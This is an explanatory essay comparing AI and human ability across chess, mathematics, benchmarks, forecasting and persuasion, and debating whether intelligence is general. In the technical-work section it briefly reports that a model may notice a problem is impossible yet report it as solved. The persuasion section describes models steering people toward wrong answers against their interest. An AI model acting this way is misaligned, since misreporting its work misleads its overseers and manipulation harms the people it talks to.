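| Chess | beginner | better than the best human | about 50 years |
| Go | beginner | better than the best human | over 30 years |
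| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The strategy game StarCraft falls in between. It came out in 1998, and DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019.

Part of the variation comes from where the range begins and ends. In chess, the range runs from someone who has just learned the rules to a world champion. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, even an untrained person has a lifetime of practice at recognising objects. The usual error rate for a trained person, about 5%, comes mostly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who first practised on several hundred of the pictures. A machine has less distance to cover when the ends of the range are this close together.

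How quickly programs cross the range of human performance also depends on when work starts. Chess programmers began in the 1950s, with computers millions of times slower than today's, and had to wait for the hardware to improve. Programs crossed the human range on ImageNet in the 2010s, when researchers already had fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs. Go programmers had no usable method early on and no simple way to score positions, and their programs stayed below professional level until neural networks could evaluate positions.

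Chess programs do not seem to have improved more slowly once they reached the level of the best humans. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the human range runs from a rating of about 800 to 2882, the highest ever recorded, and programs took about 49 years to cross it, gaining 42 points a year. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a program on an ordinary computer first passed the best humans in 2005. Stockfish's rating of 3792 is 910 points above the human record, so programs have gained about 43 points a year since then. The two rates match so closely partly by luck, because the human and computer rating scales compare poorly. Still, the match fits the idea that programs pass the human level without any special change in pace, and it counts against MIRI's claim of an almost immediate leap far past people.

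People chose each of these tasks, set its rules and decided how to measure success. ImageNet's creators picked the 1,000 categories, and AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, was still given the rules of Go and a way to tell who had won. A program can learn from five million games of self-play only if each game ends with a clear result. Adrien (2024) recommends chess for studying the effects of AI because its rules are stable, the Elo system measures strength objectively, and the subject is narrow.

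A chess teacher playing an eight-year-old may leave a bishop undefended because she wants the child to find the capture and come back next week. The chess engine Stockfish can also play weakly if someone lowers its strength setting, but it then makes mistakes whether or not the child learns from them.

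## General-purpose AI and people on mental work

Stockfish beats every human chess player but can only play chess. A general-purpose model can both draft a contract and work on a theorem. By December 2026, such models had helped to solve mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, yet they still sometimes miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. This unevenness comes partly from how developers train them.

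### How one model comes to do many tasks

Training begins with prediction. A program breaks a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neural network predicts each token from the ones before it. If the network gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error is

loss = −ln p

A network that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of France is" has a loss of 1.39. At 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, as in a network that reads X-rays, but uses trillions of tokens. The same weights must predict the next line of a proof, a recipe or a court judgment, so one network learns something about each. Developers can also add images, much as Neuro-VL combines brain scans with text.

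This first stage mostly teaches a model to imitate what people have written, including their mistakes. Developers then use reinforcement learning, the general method behind Sony AI's table tennis robot, on problems with answers that a computer can check. The model might write 16 solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version of one common method, each solution then gets a score

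A = r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the 16. If four solutions are right, r̄ is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it can already solve occasionally.

Finally, developers connect the model to tools, which turns it into an agent. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. An agent writing software can run a test, read the error message, change the code and try again, dozens of times if necessary.

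All this favours tasks with checkable results, and checking helps again when people use the finished model. Suppose a model produces a valid proof on only one attempt in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

which is about 95% for 3,000 attempts. A proof checker can throw away the failures. A couple can't hold their wedding 3,000 times and keep the best one.

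In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about self-driving cars. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by self-play in hours, while driving software took over two decades to improve in much the same way, because every round of practice on real roads had to be safe. Developers also train models on work without a checkable answer, using ratings from people or other models, but this rewards whatever looks good to the rater. Benchmarks have a related bias toward tasks that somebody can mark. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work.

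### Mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of training better than most subjects. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they could not reliably multiply. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) lists problems resolved in 2026: a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids in September, and the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

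The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This matters because the zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from a smooth estimate of their frequency, li(x). If the hypothesis holds, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

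|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π)

For x = 1,000,000 the estimate is 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. The error is 130, well inside the guaranteed limit of about 550.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that volunteers completed within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly this statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a further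 check of the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind the main theorems. It found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

So the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

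It is also hard to say how much of the achievement to credit to the machine. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*), but an expert had guided the model for months before that. A human with tools had outdone every unaided human, which is a weaker result than a machine doing so alone.

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what a model can do without such guidance. The company said that most of its results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics,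 and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. (Counts of the release differ, partly because people count results in different ways, and Williams gives 706.)

A success rate of 9% is impressive because few if any mathematicians could have tried all 4,000 problems. Mathematicians specialise, and most know a few techniques very well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly have been further apart. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The Riemann proof shows similar breadth. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most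 of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model trained on the literature of every field can try a method from one field in another without having to find a colleague who knows it.

In early December djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer can search for by brute force, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

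In less than a year and a half, machines therefore went from the level of a gifted teenager to beating the best professionals at solving open problems. MIRI's claim that machines leap past people very quickly fits this case much better than chess. Many mathematicians had expected the Riemann problem to remain unsolved for longer, and Williams notes that Terence Tao, one of the most distinguished, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

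Mathematicians don't only solve problems. They also choose questions and make the answers intelligible to others. People have made at least one important AI result intelligible, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that no zeros have a real part above some fixed number less than 1. This is weaker than Riemann's claim, but Tim Santens, another respondent in Proofs and Prompts, had thought a proof "complete science fiction". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the argument within two weeks of its release.

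### Theoretical computer science and broad measures

In theoretical computer science, AI has improved on methods that people had used for decades. A Fourier transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, repeatedly splits the job in half and takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

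In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs about

n (log n)^0.9999999999999

operations. At a million measurements this saves a few millionths of one operation, even before any overhead. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it, but says that people who complain about this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. The result showed that n log n was not the limit, and better ones soon followed. Andreas Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that by late November OpenAI had proved the full answer in the standard model of such calculations, about n√(log n) operations and no fewer. For a million measurements that is about 4.5 million, although the formula leaves out constant factors that may cancel the gain in practice.

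Hard proofs are a narrow sample of mental work. The research group Epoch AI tries to measure ability more widely with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model with capability C will score approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can therefore get comparable ratings even if they have taken mostly different tests, much as two chess players can who have never met.

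Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, five points above the previous high, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this single gain equalled roughly four months of progress. The index doesn't show whether a model has surpassed people, because it rates models against each other and includes no human score. It also misses anything the underlying benchmarks don't test.

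### Easy questions and whole jobs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of several coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front are not steaming. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question repeatedly.

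On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When they had to answer every variant in a family of questions correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 86%, so a typical leading model made at least one mistake in about 19 of the 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The top five could nearly always find the right answer at least once, so they mostly had the necessary ability but did not apply it consistently.

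Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. This slightly resembles Moravec's paradox, since the models can prove theorems that no person could but are less reliable at interpreting pictures.

Models fail easy questions less often than the exam suggests, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also make mistakes on easy questions. Still, inconsistency causes problems in practice. If an agent reads 1,000 invoices with 97% accuracy, it will get about 30 wrong, and the office manager can't find them by testing the agent on a few samples, because it may read the same invoice correctly the next time.

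More technical work shows the same problem. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), two versions of GPT-6 had first-run scores too close to separate statistically. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of one set of problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time. A single score would have hidden this difference. The study's title describes another fault, that a model may notice a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

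Few tests cover complete paid jobs. For the Remote Labor Index (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had been paid for, including animated videos, architectural drawings and computer games. Each project came with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human evaluators compared each AI agent's result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many of the rejected results were incomplete, had files that wouldn't open or looked amateurish.

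The figure dates from October 2025, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. But models had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad three months earlier, so the two kinds of ability were far apart at the time.

Models did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, from the same autumn. Its tasks also came from professionals, in 44 occupations, and experts compared the models' work with the professionals' without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases, and a few months later OpenAI reported 70.9% for a newer model. GDPval's tasks were shorter, with most of the context already written down, and usually ended in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects often required the agent to judge how something looked or sounded and to make many files fit together. A model can thus match professionals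 on well-defined parts of their work long before it can complete a whole project.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think machines will far surpass people, as they have in chess, in relatively few real-world mental tasks. They make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They argue that both tasks have a high irreducible error, which remains however skilled the forecaster or persuader is, and that people are already close to that limit.

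Forecasters' scores show what this means. The Brier score of a forecast f is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event really has a probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, which is 0.21 when p = 0.7. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and a machine that knew the exact probability would improve on that by only 0.01.

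But p depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks like a coin toss to somebody who has read 20 articles may be much more predictable for a program that has processed 20,000 articles and every local poll. So we can't use the equation to work out how close people are to the limit, and have to test whether anything forecasts better than they do.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with human forecasters on ForecastBench, which uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, the institute expected them to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December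 2025 to January 2028. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

These results fit the prediction, since the best people were still ahead. But they predate the models of 2026, and ForecastBench doesn't test only geopolitics, since it also includes questions on subjects like share prices and the weather. Even if models matched the best people, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say only that machines won't do meaningfully better. But if a model scored 0.06 on the same questions, it would be hard to argue that superforecasters had been near the limit.

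### Persuasion

Most persuasion experiments ask people for their opinion after a conversation, and changing that opinion has no consequences for them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such tests weak evidence that AI could talk anyone into doing something dangerous. They make the same criticism of an experiment in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

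*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. People took an online quiz that offered a bonus for correct answers. As they decided, they chatted with either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to persuade them of either the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders could also earn money by succeeding. The model was better at persuading people to choose wrong answers, even though doing so hurt their chances of a bonus. Their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when the model argued for wrong answers and by about 8 when a human did.

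A defender of the prediction can fairly reply that the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, whereas the prediction was about trained people, and that the quiz takers lost very little and didn't know they were acting against their interest. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is much harder than persuading them to give a wrong answer about which country a river is in.

Even so, the prediction about persuasion looks weaker than the one about forecasting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when their messages included many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model can produce a dozen relevant-sounding claims in seconds, leaving the other person no time to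 check them. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that speed gives machines little advantage outside tasks such as chess.

### Vallor's objection

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks "superhuman" is the wrong word for AI. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She argues that people are more than problem-solvers, and that the word obscures what we value most about being human and encourages people to think less of their own agency.

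In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply a similar idea to mathematics. They hold that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. Alpöge's 17 million lines don't yet allow this, so by this definition mathematicians still lack a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know it is true.

They are right that something is missing, but changing the definition of proof understates the achievement. Hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and mathematicians can now rely on those consequences even if they don't understand why it holds. Machines can also help explain proofs. Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems.

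The best reply to Vallor is that "superhuman" should refer to performance on a specific task. A crane is superhuman at lifting, and nobody concludes that it is more than a person. Used this way, the word describes only results, not consciousness or worth. The practical consequences also depend on results. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also dislike talk of superintelligence, argue that a system's power to change its surroundings matters, and that whether it is humanlike is irrelevant. An AI agent could shut down a hospital's computers without feeling anything. Vallor agrees that powerful and unreliable systems urgently need better governance.

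This reply justifies calling AI "superhuman" only at a named task. Vallor's complaint still applies to the phrase "superhuman AI" when no task is named, because it then suggests that a person is just the sum of the tasks they can do.

Whether AI has surpassed people in empathy depends on what empathy means. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum and compared the answers doctors had posted with answers from ChatGPT. Health professionals, who weren't told which answers were ChatGPT's, rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. If empathy means writing a kind and attentive reply, ChatGPT was already better than those doctors. But a frightened patient may also want somebody to be concerned about her, and ratings of the replies can't measure that.

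## Whether any intelligence is general

A model that can draft a contract and prove a theorem may use one broad ability for both, or it may have thousands of separate skills stored in the same weights. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, machines will overtake people one skill at a time, as cranes did at lifting and chess programs did at chess. If it is a single ability, a machine that surpassed people in it would outperform them at almost everything that depends on it, which no earlier tool has done.

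### The case that people are specialists

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he made the case on a podcast in December 2025. He argued that people's sense of their own intelligence as general is an illusion. As one example, he said people are terrible at chess because they explore the tree of possible moves slowly and can't hold enough of it in memory.

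In February 2026 he and three colleagues published a fuller version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as walking, planning and abstract thinking. People can also train for almost any field, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because both define generality by a list of things people can do. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, which is also how the paper explains Moravec's paradox. Most people never notice that they can't find their way by echoes, as a bat can.

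Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen as their main example. He may be the best human chess player ever, but it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

This shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, but it doesn't show that people are specialists. The furniture mover from the first section lifts much less than a crane, but he isn't more specialised than the crane. People didn't evolve to play chess, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a respectable game within a year or two, which should be impossible for a creature that could adapt only to the tasks it evolved for.

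Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy should do better by concentrating on a few tasks, because spreading that energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Their example of a successful specialized system is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think it very unlikely that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would beat the specialists at either job.

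They propose a different goal for AI research, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and also adapt to useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. But by that measure Carlsen looks much better than Stockfish, the program that beats him, which learned from hundreds of billions of positions and can't learn draughts at all.

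The proposed goal is also very broad. A machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would be general as most people use the word, whatever its designers called it.

### What a brain could learn in theory

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's podcast that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant the weaker claim that a system is general if its design lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and today's large AI models "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. With the right table, it can carry out any calculation that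 any computer can.

Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he drew the opposite lesson from chess. He wrote that it is amazing that people invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives similar evidence from geography. People evolved on the African savannah and have settled in deserts, tundra, tropical forests and ocean islands, because they could work out what clothing, shelter and farming each place needed. Klotz calls general intelligence a "meta-capability" because it helps its owner acquire other capabilities.

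Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were. Real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A person could in principle follow a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper. At ten minutes per position, however, searching 100 million positions to choose a single move would take about 1,900 years. Generality in Hassabis's sense is therefore not enough to win games. It also depends on the paper. Because a brain lacks a Turing machine's endless tape, a person with a notebook comes closer to being such a machine than an unaided person does.

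The "tiny sliver" argument is weaker than it sounds, because almost all the problems it counts have no pattern to learn. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares can form 2^100 pictures, or about 10^30, and there are 2^(2^100) ways to sort those pictures into two classes. Almost none of these sortings follow any rule, so the only way to get a typical one right is to memorise about 10^30 separate answers. No brain or computer could do that, and nobody would gain anything if it could. The chess example is stronger evidence against the idea that people are general, because the rules of chess fit on a page and people still play it badly, which shows that they have serious limits even on problems with plenty of structure.

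### No free lunch

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun also argues that a completely general intelligence can never exist because of the "no free lunch" theorems. He takes them to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the labels of the rest. Suppose there are k possible labels, and every way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely. Then the expected share of wrong guesses on the unseen inputs is

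(k − 1)/k

for every learning method, however clever. With only two labels, true and false, every method is wrong half the time.

A case with three inputs shows why. Somebody wants to know whether a bakery opens on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. There are 2³ = 8 possible patterns. The learner sees what happens on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. One method predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and another predicts the opposite:

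| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | closed | right | wrong |
| closed | closed | open | wrong | right |
| closed | open | closed | wrong | right |
| closed | open | open | right | wrong |
| open | closed | closed | right | wrong |
| open | closed | open | wrong | right |
| open | open | closed | wrong | right |
| open | open | open | right | wrong |

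Each method is right four times out of eight. Any other method would do the same, because whatever happens on Monday and Tuesday, exactly two patterns fit, one with the bakery open on Wednesday and one with it closed.

The result depends on treating all eight patterns as equally likely. Suppose instead that a quarter of bakeries open on all three days, a quarter open on none, and the other six patterns share the remaining half equally. "Same as Tuesday" is then right two-thirds of the time and "opposite of Tuesday" one-third. Unequal chances don't always help, though. If the bakery always opened on Monday and Tuesday and decided Wednesday by coin toss, no method could beat 50%. Unequal chances help a learner when they connect the cases it has seen to the ones it hasn't.

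The real world is full of such connections. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under the theorem's assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no evidence about whether the sky will be blue or green tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same objection more bluntly, arguing that the theorems contradict experience because they imply that general learning is "essentially futile".

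Computer scientists can define structure precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of 0s and 1s. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses, and no more than about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over every possible problem is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

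Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested whether real data are different, and whether one learner can exploit structure in unrelated fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the numbers into images, and used these to train networks designed for photographs. Although the images looked nothing like photographs, the networks learned to predict the right labels, and the researchers proved that much of this success would carry over to new cases. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, as did untrained language models with random weights.

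A broad learner needs broad experience as well as a preference for simple answers. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits what it has seen. It must label the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111 by their first digit, without being told that rule. If it sees only the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, it will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin flips determine which strings it sees, it will probably find the real rule. Similarly, a network trained on one hospital's scans may fail on scans from another.

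The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other learner at everything, but it allows one that does well at most of the problems people care about. It also doesn't settle whether a specialist will beat a generalist on any one of those problems, and the evidence on that is mixed. Goldblum and colleagues note that researchers once built separate systems for images, text and speech, and that a single design, the transformer, can now handle all three. But Neuro-VL, which was trained on specialised data, beat general-purpose models at reading brain scans.

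Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts. Many large models already work this way, using only some of their weights for each piece of text. A customer who wants a contract and a proof from the same model has no reason to care that it uses different weights for each.

### Scoring agents and learners

If equal weights are unrealistic, a measure of general intelligence has to weight problems in some other way. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed

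Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, in the form of a rule for choosing each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.
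- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that performs perfectly in one such environment and earns no reward elsewhere scores 1/1,024, while an agent that earns half the possible reward in ten such environments scores 5/1,024. An agent can therefore score well by doing moderately well in many environments, even if it is not the best in any of them.

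Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition because nothing with finite resources could do well across so many environments. That is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of research, but the formula can still rank agents that are far from perfect. A more serious problem is that no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also have little to do with what people value, since a simple coin-guessing game counts for far more than a hospital ward.

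In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the system started with, how much practice it had, and how much new situations differ from that practice. A professional Go player who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero needed about 45 times as many. The program became the better player, but it may have been the less efficient learner. The professional also had advantages, including a brain shaped by evolution and teachers who explained the game.

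How general today's AI looks depends on which of the two kinds of measure is used. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, thinks he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence (AGI) if he had seen them seven years ago. But according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he thinks they still can't learn from experience. A model that can perform a huge range of tasks when it is first used may be no better at them six months later.

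### More than one dimension

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity. Kelly thinks people picture it as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, geniuses near the top and AI climbing past them. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is bad at most other things. Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

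If intelligence has many dimensions, some comparisons have no single answer, but others have a clear one. Suppose Anna scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in French, and Ben scores 60 and 70. Which of them is the better student depends on how much each subject counts. But if Clara scores 95 and 80, she is ahead of both however we weight the subjects. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a lead like Clara's in practically every field.

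Kelly therefore also needs to show that no machine will be in Clara's position. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is still true in late 2026, even of Tiangong Ultra, which outran Bolt and then hit a padded wall.

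Physical trade-offs are severe because a body can have only one shape at a time. The mass that steadies a crane would hinder a machine working in a stairwell. Software is much less constrained, since adding a chess program to a laptop doesn't make its spreadsheet worse. Skills that share weights can interfere with each other (negative transfer), but developers can add more weights or let the model call a separate program. Kelly's comparison with machinery is therefore good evidence about robots but much weaker evidence about software.

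### The common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers now usually estimate g as the weighted sum of test scores that best accounts for the differences between people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that this sum typically accounts for 40–60% of those differences. Different sets of tests give nearly the same ranking of people by g, and g helps to predict exam results and performance at work.

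This makes it hard to believe that human abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't show that people have one general capacity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation, that each test draws on many small abilities and different tests draw on some of the same ones. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small abilities and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 25, which produces a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the common factor accounts for

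(1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55%

of the differences between people. That is inside the range that psychologists actually find, although nobody in this example has any general ability.

Krakauer applied the same method to 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025, using benchmarks in place of tests. Wherever there were enough results to compare two benchmarks, models that did better on one also tended to do better on the other. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the differences in their scores. Much of that is because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor still explained 77%.

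The paper's title refers to a fall in this figure. The common factor explained 92% of the differences among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising their models in different ways. On a smaller set of benchmarks, the figure for the newest group was 64%, but that group contained only four models, and the statistical tests never confirmed a second factor.

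Seven models is also a very small sample, and the drop may have another cause. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences in their scores are largely due to chance, which weakens their correlation with other results.

Krakauer also reports that once the common factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and reads this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. Much of this result follows from arithmetic. When a common factor draws about equally on five benchmarks, the remainders of each model's scores must sum to roughly zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative remainders on others. If the remainders are about the same size, the average correlation must be about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. Which benchmarks remain positively correlated,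 such as competition mathematics and advanced science, is more informative than the fact that most correlations are negative.

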